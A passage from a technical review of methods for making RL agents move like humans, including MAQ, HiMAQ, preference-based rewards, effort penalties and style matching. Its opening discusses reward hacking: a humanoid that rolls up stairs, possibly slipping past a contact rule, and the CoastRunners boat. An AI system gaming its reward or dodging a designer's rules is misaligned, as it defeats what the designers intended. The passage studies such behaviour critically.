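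Hansen and colleagues call the result reward hacking. This is reasonable because they wanted policies that earn a high return and look natural, and rolling earns a high return but looks unnatural. Rolling is also reward hacking under Skalse and colleagues' definition if the true reward ranks walking above it.

The other view is that the agent found a valid solution. The task was to move forward over stairs, and TD-MPC2 did this faster. If the designer only wanted the humanoid to reach the top, rolling is as legitimate as going over a high-jump bar backwards. The boat in CoastRunners, by contrast, failed regardless of how its behaviour looked, because it never finished its race.

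It matters how the roll got past the contact rule. Hansen and colleagues added that rule to stop unrealistic behaviour, so it is good evidence of what they did not want. If the agent could bounce up the steps on its back because the software checked only for contact with the floor, it had found a loophole, and even someone with no interest in human-likeness could rightly call that "hacking". If only its feet touched the steps, it obeyed the rule, and the objection is that its behaviour looked wrong. From the published description, only the objection about how it looked is certain to apply.

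A designer might also object to rolling for practical reasons. A real robot that rolled could break its head or hands, and it couldn't carry anything. The simulation had no penalty for damage and no objects to carry, so neither problem affected the return.

The stairs are the only one of the eight tasks on which the human-like agent, Puppeteer, clearly scored lower than TD-MPC2, and some of that gap may come from limits in Puppeteer's training. Puppeteer had not reached the best return possible for an agent of its kind. It did substantially better when Hansen and colleagues first trained its upper agent on the corridor and then moved it to the other camera tasks. Its tracker also copied movements more accurately when it had more clips to learn from, so more clips might have made Puppeteer climb faster. The experiment can't separate the effect of these limits from the reward lost by walking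 like a person.

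## A robot hand that opens doors and hammers nails

The humanoid studies reported the agents' return (the total reward they earned) but did not test task success separately. *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured return, task success and human-likeness separately for a simulated robot hand. Its method, Macro Action Quantization (MAQ), restricts an agent to short sequences of actions learned from human demonstrations.

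The hand has 24 joints and sits on a movable arm. Its four tasks come from a public benchmark, D4RL:

- Door: undo a latch and swing the door fully open.
- Hammer: pick up a hammer and drive a nail into a board.
- Pen: turn a pen in the hand until it matches a target orientation.
- Relocate: pick up a ball and carry it to a target position.

D4RL also supplies 25 successful demonstrations of each task, by people who operated the simulated hand remotely.

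### The reward for opening a door

At each step of the Door task, the agent sets 28 numbers, which are target positions for the joints of the hand and arm. The Farama Foundation's *Adroit Door*, the documentation for a maintained version of the environment, gives a standard reward that amounts to

reward = bonus − 0.1 × (distance from palm to handle) − 0.1 × (angle the door still has to open)² − 0.00001 × (overall joint speed)

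The bonus is 2 points once the door has opened more than 11 degrees, 8 points past 57 degrees and 10 points past 77 degrees. Keeping the palm near the handle raises the score, but gripping the handle doesn't affect it.

The episode runs for 200 steps even if the door opens early, and the hand keeps receiving the bonus at every step while the door is open. A hand that has the door open by step 60 therefore receives the top bonus 60 more times than one that takes until step 120. The penalty for joint speed is far too small to offset this. The success test only requires the door to be fully open within the 200 steps. The return thus behaves like the timed reward in the reaching example, and the success test behaves like the deadline reward.

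### Compressing human movement into a codebook

MAQ starts by cutting the demonstrations into overlapping segments of nine consecutive actions (eight in the experiments with one of the learning methods). The Hammer demonstrations average 451 steps. If the cutting window moves one step at a time, the 22 demonstrations used for training yield nearly ten thousand segments. MAQ compresses these into 16 entries with a neural network known as a conditional vector-quantized variational autoencoder, which works in three stages:

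1. An encoder turns a segment, together with the state in which it began, into a list of 256 numbers.
2. The network looks up the nearest entry in a codebook, which holds 16 lists of the same length.
3. A decoder receives that entry and the starting state, and tries to reproduce the nine original actions.

Training reduces the sum of three squared errors. The first is the difference between the original actions and the reproduced ones. The second and third both measure the distance between the encoder's output and the codebook entry, but the second is used to adjust only the entry, and the third, which has a quarter of the weight, is used to adjust only the encoder's output.

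Suppose each list had two numbers and the codebook had two entries, (0, 0) and (4, 0). A segment that the encoder places at (1, 1) is 1.4 away from (0, 0) and 3.2 away from (4, 0), so the network uses (0, 0). Training then pulls that entry towards (1, 1) and, more weakly, the encoding towards (0, 0). After many segments, each entry stands for a group of similar human movements. The whole process takes less than five minutes on average.

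Reinforcement learning then trains a policy to pick one of the 16 codebook entries based on the current state. The decoder converts the entry and the state into nine actions, and the hand performs all nine before the policy picks again. The same entry can produce different actions in different states, so the entries are not fixed gestures. In a 200-step episode, the policy makes at most 23 choices, whereas an ordinary agent sets 28 numbers at every step.

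### Restricting the actions instead of changing the reward

MAQ does not alter the reward. Guo and colleagues contrast it with earlier work that penalized agents for behaviour such as spinning and shaking, which requires somebody to define each fault by hand. A penalty also deters an odd movement only if its weight is high enough, as with the effort penalty in the reaching example. With a codebook, the agent can't make a movement that the decoder can't produce, however much reward it would earn. Puppeteer's tracker constrained the humanoid in a similar way.

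The restriction applies only to nine-step segments, so an agent can string human-like segments together in an order that no person would use. The decoder also only approximates what people did, and in a state unlike any in the demonstrations, its output may not resemble human movement at all. The restriction also slows the hand's reactions, because the hand can't respond to a slip until it has finished the current nine actions.

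### Dynamic time warping and Wasserstein distance

Guo and colleagues measured human-likeness by comparing the agents' movements with demonstrations not used for the codebook. They calculated two kinds of distance, where a smaller distance means the movements are more similar.

A person might move a single joint through the angles 0, 1, 2, 3. One agent might pause at the start and move through 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, while another might visit the same angles in the order 0, 2, 1, 3.

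Dynamic time warping (DTW) lines up two sequences from beginning to end. One moment in either sequence may match several neighbouring moments in the other, but the matching can't go backwards. The distance is the smallest possible total of the differences between matched moments. For the hesitant agent, both zeros match the person's single zero and everything else matches exactly, so the distance is 0. For the agent with the different order, the best alignment matches 1 with 2 and 2 with 1, so the distance is 2.

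Wasserstein distance ignores the order of values in a sequence. It treats each sequence as a pile of values and measures how far, on average, material has to move to turn one pile into the other. The agent with the different order has the same pile as the person, so its distance is 0. The hesitant agent spends 40% of its time at angle 0, compared with 25% for the person. Turning its pile into the person's means moving 0.15 of the material from 0 to 1, 0.10 from 1 to 2 and 0.05 from 2 to 3, for a total distance of 0.3.

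| Agent's angles (person: 0, 1, 2, 3) | DTW | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0, 2, 1, 3 | 2 | 0 |

In the robot tasks, a list of numbers represents each moment instead of a single angle. The state in the Door task has 39 numbers, including the latch and hinge angles. Guo and colleagues calculated both distances separately for states and actions, which gives four measures.

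Both distances largely ignore overall speed. A hand that follows a human path at twice human speed throughout would score well on both, although the motion might look strange to a person watching.

### A scale from random to human

Raw distances differ greatly between tasks, so Guo and colleagues converted them to a score:

score = 1 − (agent − human) / (random − human)

Here "agent" is the distance from the agent's movements to the human test recordings, "human" is the distance among those recordings, and "random" is the distance from a randomly moving hand to those recordings. If the human distance is 10 and the random distance is 30, an agent with a distance of 18 scores 1 − 8/20 = 0.6. An agent with a distance of 34 scores 1 − 24/20 = −0.2, which makes it less human-like than random movement.

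Negative scores are common among agents without MAQ. A random hand probably jitters around its starting pose, which is also where the human recordings begin. An agent that moves purposefully but strangely can end up much further from anything in the recordings.

A score of 1 is harder to reach than it looks. Guo and colleagues kept only three of the 25 demonstrations in each task for testing, so the human distance is an average over three recordings. Judging by the paper's formula and raw numbers, this average includes each recording's distance to itself, which is zero, and that would make it about a third smaller than the typical distance between two different recordings.

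The 22 training demonstrations provide a fairer standard. Putting their published raw distances into the same formula gives the first column of this table, which uses DTW on states:

| Task | Other human recordings | SAC | RLPD | MAQ+RLPD | MAQ+IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door | 0.80 | −0.39 | −0.06 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Hammer | 0.51 | −1.10 | −0.03 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Pen | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
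| Relocate | 0.71 | −0.55 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.52 |

SAC, RLPD and IQL are learning methods, described below. By this measure, MAQ agents on Door are about as close to the test recordings as other human recordings are. On Relocate, they are much further away than the human recordings. On Pen, even plain RLPD is as close as the human recordings, so the measure can barely be used to distinguish agents from people on that task.

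On Hammer, both MAQ agents in the table score higher than the human recordings, but this doesn't mean they move more like humans than people do. Each codebook entry summarizes many demonstrations, and an averaged movement can be closer to each demonstration than the demonstrations are to one another. DTW also adds up differences over the whole movement, which favours agents whose episodes stop at 200 steps.

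### Results on the four tasks

Guo and colleagues trained agents using three learning methods, each with and without MAQ. SAC learns only from its own attempts and the reward, so it is a task-only agent. RLPD also learns from its own attempts, but half of its training data comes from recorded demonstrations. IQL trains first on the demonstrations alone and then practices the task.

They added behaviour cloning as a comparison. It uses no reward and learns to output the action that a person took in each state. All the success rates below are averages over three training runs.

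| Task | Cloning | SAC | MAQ+SAC | IQL | MAQ+IQL | RLPD | MAQ+RLPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Hammer | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Pen | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Relocate | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Average | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.52 |

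Behaviour cloning almost never succeeds except on Pen. Its movements aren't especially human-like, with an average state similarity of 0.16, compared with 0.56 or more for the MAQ agents. A likely reason is that small errors accumulate. Once the hand drifts to a position absent from the demonstrations, the cloned policy has no example to copy and no reward to guide it back.

On Door, plain RLPD succeeds 96 percent of the time. It presses the handle with the back of the hand while pulling the door, without holding the handle properly. With MAQ, the hand grips the handle, turns it and pulls. State similarity rises from −0.06 to 0.76. Success is 93 percent, and the difference in success is well within the variation between training runs.

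On Door, Guo and colleagues report that RLPD earns substantially more reward than MAQ+RLPD because it opens the door faster. Human-like movement therefore lowers the return but has almost no effect on task success. A designer who looked only at the training curves would conclude that MAQ had made the agent worse at opening doors.

RLPD also shows that human data alone doesn't make an agent move like a person. It trains on human recordings throughout, but uses them to learn which actions lead to reward, so the agent can depart from the recorded movements once it finds a faster way.

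On Hammer, success falls from 100 percent to 56 percent, and the three MAQ runs vary widely. Plain RLPD drives the nail in with one very forceful blow, whereas MAQ+RLPD taps several times, as people do. The human demonstrations take 451 steps on average, so the average demonstration would fail under the agents' 200-step limit.

Guo and colleagues tested this explanation by extending the limit to 450 steps, and MAQ+RLPD's success rose to 72 percent. They say the agent maintained its human-likeness, but all four distances from the human recordings increased. The state similarity score works out to about 0.50, down from 0.68. Since other human recordings score about 0.51, this may only mean that the shorter episodes had inflated the agent's score.

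Changing the segment length gave further evidence that success can fall even when similarity to human behavior does not. With single actions instead of segments of nine, MAQ+RLPD kept the same average Wasserstein score for actions, 0.70, but its success rate fell from 52 percent to 25 percent. Guo and colleagues note that the actions in short sequences can look human-like without completing the task. Segments of six actions scored slightly better than segments of nine on three of the four similarity measures, but succeeded only 40 percent of the time.

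### Why success rose for IQL and fell for RLPD

MAQ raised IQL's average success from 14 to 39 percent and lowered RLPD's from 68 to 52 percent. As the reaching example showed, a restriction can't raise the best achievable score, so IQL's gain must come from better training.

IQL and SAC were far from the best possible policies on most tasks. Choosing among 16 plausible movements is much easier to learn than setting dozens of joint positions at every step. *Continuous Control with Action Quantization from Demonstrations* describes an earlier method, which gives the agent a short list of human-like single actions in each state and outperformed SAC. According to the paper, the method helps because the agent has fewer actions to explore and all of them are plausible.

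Committing to several actions at once may also help. In *Coarse-to-fine Q-Network with Action Sequence for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Seo and Abbeel (2025) found that a model predicts future reward more accurately when it uses a whole sequence of actions.

RLPD had much less to gain. It already succeeded every time on Hammer, so MAQ couldn't raise its success rate there. Some of the drop in success on that task came from the time limit. The rest could come from the restriction itself or from training that failed to find the best sequence of codebook entries, and these results can't separate the two.

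The codebook can also pass on the weaknesses of its demonstrations. When Guo and colleagues built it from a random quarter of the Door demonstrations, MAQ+RLPD's success fell from 93 to 48 percent. With the lowest-reward quarter, it fell to 3 percent. On Pen, success fell from 42 percent to between 20 and 23 percent, although they cite Pen as a task where success stays stable.

### The study with 19 raters

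Guo and colleagues asked 19 people to judge video clips in two tests. In the first, which they call a Turing test, raters saw pairs of clips, one of a human demonstration and one of an agent, and chose the human. Each rater saw every agent once per task, for a total of 76 answers per agent. Raters who couldn't tell the difference would mistake the agent for the human about half the time.

| Agent | Share of pairs in which raters took it for the human |
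|---|---|
| MAQ+RLPD | 39% |
| MAQ+SAC | 34% |
| MAQ+IQL | 32% |
| Behaviour cloning | 24% |
| RLPD | 24% |
| SAC | 19% |
| IQL | 13% |

These results support the claim that MAQ makes agents look more human. Each learning method fooled raters at least 15 percentage points more often with MAQ than without it.

These results give much weaker support to the claim in Guo and colleagues' conference slides that the agent is "nearly indistinguishable from humans". Raters picked the real human in 61 percent of the pairs with MAQ+RLPD and the agent in the other 39 percent. A later section calculates the uncertainty in the 39 percent figure. The paper's appendix states that evaluators can reliably identify genuine human behaviour.

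In the second test, raters chose the more human-like of two clips that could both come from agents. Human demonstrations won 74 percent of their comparisons and MAQ+RLPD won 71 percent. These figures are averages over many opponents, including weak ones, so they could be close even if raters usually preferred the human demonstrations when the two were paired. They therefore don't establish that MAQ+RLPD's performance is comparable to a human's, as Guo and colleagues conclude. In the first test, which compared agents directly with humans, MAQ+RLPD won 39 percent of its comparisons.

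The raters seem to have judged competence as well as style, since they complained that some agents couldn't lift the hammer or threw it. Plain IQL and SAC fail most of the time, so some of their low scores may reflect failure rather than strange movement. RLPD is a more convincing comparison because it succeeds more often than MAQ+RLPD overall but still looks less human, and one rater wrote that it "opened the door rudely".

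An agent can also look human without succeeding. MAQ+IQL never completed the Hammer task in the success tests, yet four raters ranked it the most human-like on that task, while five chose the human demonstration. On Pen, six raters ranked MAQ+IQL first, five ranked plain RLPD first, and two ranked the human first.

### A second codebook

A different team presented a successor called HiMAQ in *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization* (Luqman, Nizamani and colleagues, 2026). They argue that a single codebook loses too much detail because one entry may have to cover an approach, a grasp and the first contact with an object.

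HiMAQ adds a larger codebook of finer movements. With IQL and RLPD, the fine codebook has 64 entries and the coarse one has 16. During training on the demonstrations, the fine entries summarize the human segments, and the coarse entries summarize the fine ones. The policy then picks a fine entry, the program finds the nearest coarse entry, and the decoder turns that entry into actions.

| Average success | Without a codebook | MAQ | HiMAQ |
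|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| SAC | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| RLPD | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.61 |

Average human-likeness also improved slightly for all three methods. With IQL, for example, state similarity rose from 0.64 to 0.67.

HiMAQ+IQL has the same average success as unrestricted RLPD, 68 percent, but its state similarity is 0.67, compared with about 0.1 for RLPD. It succeeds less often on Hammer (87 percent against 100) and slightly more often on Pen and Relocate. Its state similarity on Hammer is 0.68, the same as MAQ+RLPD's, and Luqman and colleagues state that they kept the same tasks and settings. If they did, a hand can move this much like the human recordings and still succeed 87 percent of the time within the time limit, so most of MAQ+RLPD's shortfall on Hammer came from its codebook or its training. The hand may follow a human path faster than a person would, which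 DTW hardly penalizes.

The tie isn't a clean comparison of equally trained agents, because IQL had an extra million training steps on the demonstrations. Luqman and colleagues also tried three sizes for the fine codebook and reported the one that worked best on these same four tasks. HiMAQ+IQL succeeded on Hammer 27 percent of the time with 32 fine entries and 87 percent with 64. Luqman and colleagues took the older agents' results from Guo and colleagues' paper because their own repeat runs came out slightly worse.

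In one experiment, they kept the codebooks and decoder fixed but let the policy choose directly among the 16 coarse entries. Average success for HiMAQ+RLPD fell from 61 to 51 percent. The decoder only receives coarse entries, so the 64 fine entries don't give the hand any more movements. Unless the difference is due to chance (they trained each version three times), the fine entries must make good choices easier to learn during training.

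Luqman and colleagues also repeated the rating study with 22 people. For each agent and task, they ranked 25 recorded attempts by a combination of success and human-likeness and drew the clips from the top five, so the ratings describe each agent near its best. Raters took HiMAQ+RLPD for the human in 43 percent of pairs and MAQ+RLPD in 37 percent, close to its 39 percent in the original study.

In the ranking test, however, MAQ+RLPD won only 48 percent of its comparisons, down from 71 percent in an earlier ranking. The new ranking left out behaviour cloning and the plain learning methods, which MAQ+RLPD had often beaten, and added three HiMAQ agents. The human demonstrations won 71 percent of their comparisons, and HiMAQ+RLPD came closest to them with 54 percent.

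Raters also judged some of the human clips to be non-human. One rater did so for a real Relocate demonstration because the hand overshot the target and corrected itself twice. Luqman and colleagues attribute this to the hand being operated remotely, which made some of the recorded movements jerky. An agent that copied those recordings perfectly would reproduce the jerky movements.

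## Jumping and walking with the missing terms added to the reward

Macro Action Quantization left the reward unchanged and limited what the hand could do. A designer can instead leave the actions unrestricted and add the missing terms to the reward. Knowing which terms to add is difficult, and even a jump can be hard to specify.

In *DreamControl*, Kalaria, Harithas and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated Unitree G1, a small humanoid robot, to jump. In one version, the reward depended on how close the pelvis came to a target above it. A jump starts with a crouch, which moves the pelvis away from the target and so lowers the reward. The agent learned only to stretch its knees and succeeded in none of 1,000 trials. Kalaria and colleagues then generated jumps with a model trained on human motion data and added a reward for following them, and the agent succeeded every time.

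They also showed 40 people side-by-side videos and asked which looked more human-like. For the jump, raters chose the agent with human-like targets 95 percent of the time, but the other agent couldn't jump at all. The punching task is a fairer comparison because both agents succeeded in at least 99.7 percent of trials. Raters still chose the agent with human-like targets 92.5 percent of the time.

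### Voting on videos of a jump

People can usually recognise a good jump even if they can't write a formula for one. Christiano and colleagues (2017) built a training method on this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. A person watches two short clips of the agent and picks the better one. A neural network learns to assign a reward to each moment, so that the clips people pick tend to have higher totals. If the totals for two clips are R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that the person picks the first is

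e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

With totals of 2 and 1, this is 73 percent. Training adjusts the network to make the person's choices as probable as possible. Meanwhile, the agent learns to earn the predicted reward and produces new clips for the person to compare. After about 900 comparisons, a simulated one-legged robot could do backflips and land upright.

The network starts with no knowledge of the task, which is why it needs so many comparisons. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *ICPL*, replaced it with a language model that writes the reward as code. Each round has four steps:

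1. The language model writes six reward functions, based on a description of the task and part of the simulator's code.
2. Reinforcement learning trains an agent on each one.
3. A person watches a video of each agent and picks the best and the worst.
4. The language model receives the code behind both, along with records of how earlier winners differed and how their terms changed during training. It then writes six more.

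Finding the best of six videos takes five comparisons, and finding the worst of the other five takes four, so each round takes nine. Five rounds take 45 comparisons, and choosing an overall winner takes four more, for a total of 49.

Yu and colleagues first tested the method with a program that voted according to a hidden score. On a running humanoid, ICPL scored 9.2 with 49 comparisons. The best of three older methods, which train a network as Christiano and colleagues did, scored 6.2 with 15,000 comparisons. Most of that advantage didn't depend on voting, since the language model's reward functions scored 8.3 without any votes. With real people voting, they scored 8.4.

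Jumping "like a real human" is a better test of voting because it has no obvious score. The most common result was what Yu and colleagues call a "leg-lift jump", in which the humanoid raises one leg, pushes off with the other, and then lowers the raised leg to stay in the air longer. This is a jump in the minimal sense that the body leaves the ground. Yu and colleagues expect that selecting by height alone would have favoured it, and they report that such candidates improved little in later rounds.

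The volunteer rejected this jump in the first round. It was successful but the wrong kind of jump, and they preferred a humanoid that seemed to be trying to jump with both legs, even though it never left the ground. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the humanoid bent both legs and lowered its upper body before taking off.

The published code shows how little of this movement the reward describes. In every round it amounts to

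reward = exp(rise / T₁) + exp(−horizontal movement / T₂) + exp(−force on the feet / T₃) + exp(−leg bend / T₄)

Rise is how far the torso moves up in one step, and leg bend is an average of the knee and ankle angles. Each T controls how sharply its term responds.

| Round | T₁ (rise) | T₂ (horizontal) | T₃ (force) | T₄ (leg bend) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.05 |
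| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.02 |

As T₁ falls, an explosive take-off becomes more valuable. In the first version, rising 3 centimetres in one step adds 0.35 to the reward, and spreading the same rise over three steps adds 0.32. In the last version, the one-step rise adds 1.72 and the three-step rise adds 1.19.

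The leg term discourages the crouch. Its value is highest when the legs stay in their neutral position, although a comment in the code describes it as encouraging them to move. In the last version, an average bend of 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, reduces the term from 1 to less than 0.01. The humanoid bent its legs anyway, presumably because the higher jump earned more reward. The votes therefore selected a reward that happened to produce a crouching jump in training, even though it did not describe one. The humanoid trained by Heess and colleagues changed its gait from run to run under identical settings, so the same code might not produce the same jump twice.

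To test the result, Yu and colleagues had the language model write 180 reward functions without feedback, and a volunteer picked the best resulting video. Seventeen of 20 other volunteers preferred the voting method's jump to this one. A six-round voting run trains only 36 agents, so its success didn't come from trying more candidates. But all 20 people judged the same two videos, and they chose the one they preferred, which may not be the one that looked more human.

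Voters can choose only from the behaviours that training produces. If no first-round video had shown the humanoid trying to jump with both legs, the volunteer would have had nothing promising to pick. Yu and colleagues observed that results depend on how varied the first reward functions are. Each round also takes several hours of training, and a different voter might end up with a different jump.

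### Effort, muscles and gait

With voting, a person has to judge every new movement. A general principle that produced human-like movement would avoid this, and minimizing effort is an obvious candidate because people tend to walk in ways that save energy.

Fu and colleagues (2021) tested the idea on a four-legged robot in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*. The reward rose when the robot kept to a commanded speed and fell as the robot used more mechanical energy, which depends on each joint's torque multiplied by its speed. The reward had no term for any particular gait, and the training used no animal recordings. The robot walked at low speed, trotted at moderate speed and changed gait again at high speed, much as horses and sheep do.

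Extending this to people requires a definition of effort that fits the human body. Someone holding a half-squat does no mechanical work at the knees, because the joints aren't moving, but their muscles soon tire. A penalty on mechanical energy would not discourage a simulated body from standing like that. A penalty on squared torque would, but it would not count the energy used in tensing opposing muscles, because two muscles that pull equally hard in opposite directions produce no net torque.

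Simulating the muscles themselves solves this, and designers can then penalize how strongly each one is active. The penalty's formula affects how the body divides a load among its muscles. Suppose one muscle at 60 percent activity can do the same job as two identical muscles at 30 percent each. If the penalty is proportional to activity, it is 0.6 either way. If it is proportional to the cube of activity, it is 0.216 for one muscle and 0.054 for two, so sharing the load cuts the penalty to a quarter.

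Schumacher and colleagues (2023) trained simulated bodies with up to 90 muscles in *Natural and Robust Walking using Reinforcement Learning without Demonstrations in High-Dimensional Musculoskeletal Models*. Their reward encouraged walking at a target speed and penalized muscle effort, forcing joints against their limits, and hitting the ground too hard. They increased the effort penalty during training only as long as the body kept walking well. A large penalty from the start could teach a body to save effort by not walking, as happened to some of Seyde and colleagues' agents. They used recordings of human walking only to check the result, and the simulated leg movements resembled them in several respects but not all.

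This suggests that much of how the legs move in steady walking follows from anatomy and effort. The simulation still uses human data, because the lengths, strengths and attachment points of its muscles come from measurements of people.

Penalizing effort also doesn't guarantee human-like movement. Two arm positions that require nearly the same energy can look very different. Training may also fail to find the low-energy gait, as with the humanoid in the first section that hopped or walked depending on its starting pose. And a robot's motors use energy differently from muscles, so the gait that uses the least energy for a robot need not be the one a person would choose. Even in the simple model of a reaching hand, an effort penalty made the movement gentler, but it still began with a jolt.

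Smoothness results from robots are hard to interpret. In Kalaria and colleagues' jumping task, average jerk fell from 236 to 149 m/s³ when human-like targets were added to the reward. But the full reward also penalized torque, acceleration and abrupt commands, while the comparison agent had only task rewards, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the targets from that of the penalties.

### Penalties for shaking and spinning

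In first-person video games, the agent moves a camera rather than a body, so simulating muscles doesn't make its behavior more human-like. Trained agents often shake the view rapidly or spin on the spot, which would disorient a human player. The reward usually doesn't discourage this.

Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Human-Like RL*, added costs for shaking and spinning. With a fixed weight, a designer has to guess how much oddness is worth one point of score. They instead set a minimum score and looked for the policy with the lowest behavioural cost that still reached it:

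minimise C(π) subject to J(π) ≥ the chosen minimum

Here C(π) is the policy's expected behavioural cost, and J(π) is again its expected return. In effect, this picks the least odd policy from the near-optimal set. During training, the cost is given more weight when the return is well above the minimum and less when it falls below. Ho and colleagues reported much less shaking and spinning with about the same performance.

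Someone still has to define each fault. Lin (2025), a co-author of the earlier study, argues in *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* that this is easier than defining human behaviour. People play in different and sometimes incompatible ways, so no single player can serve as the standard, but it is often much clearer when a behaviour is not human. Lin therefore proposes a "negative definition" that rules out clearly non-human behaviour and leaves the rest open.

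His test used a more general penalty. An encoder converts each screen image into one of a limited number of codes, and the agent loses reward whenever it returns to a code from the previous eight steps, but not when the code stays the same from one step to the next. The penalty requires no information about what each button does, unlike a rule about camera movements.

Lin trained three versions of an agent on 14 games in DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D environments. One version had no penalty, one had a hand-written penalty for shaking and spinning, and one had the loop penalty. The table gives five of the games, and each figure is an average over three runs.

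| Game | Behaviour cost: none / hand-written / loop | Score: none / hand-written / loop |
|---|---|---|
| Keys and doors | 65.6 / 1.1 / 17.0 | 23.9 / 19.5 / 30.0 |
| Water maze | 201.3 / 13.4 / 60.5 | 25.3 / 26.6 / 27.0 |
| Laser tag, three opponents | 285.1 / 0.7 / 117.5 | 1.4 / 3.1 / −0.2 |
| Goal locations | 170.3 / 1.5 / 71.5 | 93.6 / 39.1 / 60.0 |
| Sky maze | 109.3 / 0.1 / 1.1 | 16.6 / 2.1 / 0.0 |

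The loop penalty typically cut the behaviour cost by about two thirds, and the hand-written penalty cut it by at least 84 percent in every game. The behaviour cost probably measures the same shaking and spinning that the hand-written penalty targets, which would make the 84 percent figure less impressive.

With the loop penalty, scores rose in five games, fell in eight and stayed the same in one. With the hand-written penalty, they rose in five and fell in nine. Some of the largest drops were in exploration games, where players have good reason to look around and retrace their steps.

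In the sky maze, the loop penalty removed 99 percent of the odd behaviour, but the score fell to zero. If human-likeness is defined only as the absence of shaking, spinning and going round in circles, an agent can meet the definition by standing still, without playing the game. The loop rule also exempts a motionless agent from the penalty. The comparison included no human players, so it doesn't show how often people loop, and no raters judged whether the remaining behaviour looked human.

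Lin also describes a racing-game agent that learned from a positive standard, which gives an agent much more to learn from. An agent rewarded for speed zigzagged on straights, took corners wide and averaged 37.4 seconds per lap. Another version earned reward for reaching situations that appeared in recordings of good human players, and more if it also chose the same action. With the best recordings, it drove straighter, took the inside of corners and averaged 35.5 seconds, close to a professional's 35.4. But the result depends on which people the agent copies, and recordings of overly cautious players produced laps of 52 seconds.

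### Why copying a movement can make a robot fall

A motion-capture clip shows in detail how the robot should move. In the simplest form of tracking, the clip plays as the robot moves, and at every moment the robot earns more reward the closer its joints are to the pose in the current frame.

A push creates a conflict. To stay upright, the robot may have to step sideways, twist its trunk or throw out an arm, but the clip continues to show an ordinary stride. A typical tracking reward is

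exp(−average of (joint error / tolerance)²)

If every joint is off by twice its tolerance while the robot recovers, the style reward falls from 1 to e⁻⁴, or about 0.02.

A made-up calculation shows how this can lead to falls. Suppose steady walking earns one point per step for the task and one for style, and the discount factor is 0.99. The discounted future reward is then about 200 points, and a fall loses all of it. If staying close to the clip during a recovery earns 30 more points of style reward, an agent that maximises its return will stay close unless doing so raises the chance of falling by more than 15 percentage points.

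Timing causes a second conflict. After a stumble, the robot may be half a stride behind the clip or in a different place from the person in the clip. Tracking then rewards the robot for catching up when it should continue from where it is.

### Style targets that depend on the legs

*Predictive Style Matching* (Nedelchev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues, 2026) replaced the clip with a network trained on recordings of people walking, retargeted to the Unitree G1. The network takes the last half second of leg movement and the commanded speed and direction, and predicts 17 joint angles in the waist and arms. It also predicts eight features of the gait and body, including step length, step width and pelvis height.

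During reinforcement learning, the robot earns extra reward for matching these predictions. If a push forces its legs into a wide step, the targets change with the legs instead of following a fixed clip. Nedelchev and colleagues trained the robot to walk and keep its balance before turning on the style reward. The finished controller runs without the predictor.

They compared it with a task-only agent and a clip-tracking agent. All three had the same basic walking reward. Both agents with style rewards learned to balance before learning style, so the order of training can't explain the differences between them. All the results below come from simulation. The style distances were calculated with dynamic time warping on undisturbed walks, and the fall rates and recovery times come from walks with pushes and sudden changes of speed.

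| Measure | Task-only | Predictive Style Matching | Clip tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper-body distance from the clip | 2.41 | 0.31 | below 0.31 |
| Gait distance from the clip | 0.81 | 0.21 | below 0.21 |
| Fall rate | 4.1% | 4.4% | 21.5% |
| Time to regain commanded speed | about 0.9 s | about 0.9 s | 1.80 s |

By these measures, Predictive Style Matching achieves most of the human-like movement with almost no loss of balance. The task-only reward already penalised abrupt commands and hard impacts, but those penalties alone did not produce human-like arm movement. Clip tracking stays closest to the human recordings, as expected, because the test compares it with the clips it learned to copy. It fell most often after sideways pushes, where the movement needed to recover differs most from ordinary walking.

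The explanation for the low fall rate is plausible but not fully tested. The predictor learned from people walking, not recovering from a shove, so its training data may contain nothing like an emergency step. Its targets for such a step might still be sensible, or they might only interfere less than a clip does. Comparing the targets with recordings of people who had just been pushed would help to settle which is true.

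The style distances come only from undisturbed walks, so they also don't show whether the robot moves like a person while recovering from a disturbance. Nedelchev and colleagues ran the controller on a real G1 and describe it as robust to pushes, but the fall rates are from simulation.

### Practising with and without a reference

Wang, Mungai and colleagues at the RAI Institute, a robotics laboratory, dealt with the conflict by using the reference for only part of the training. In *Generalizing from References using a Multi-Task Reference and Goal-Driven RL Framework*, they trained a single policy on two versions of a task. In the imitation version, the robot starts in a pose from the reference and earns reward for matching the reference as it moves. In the other, it starts somewhere random and earns reward only for reaching the goal, staying upright and moving without excessive torque or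 abrupt commands.

In both versions, the policy receives only the robot's state and the goal's position, not the reference, so whatever it learns by imitation also affects how it moves when there is nothing to copy. Training starts mostly with imitation, while a simulated force helps hold the robot up. As the robot gets better at matching the reference, the force fades and the goal-only version becomes more common.

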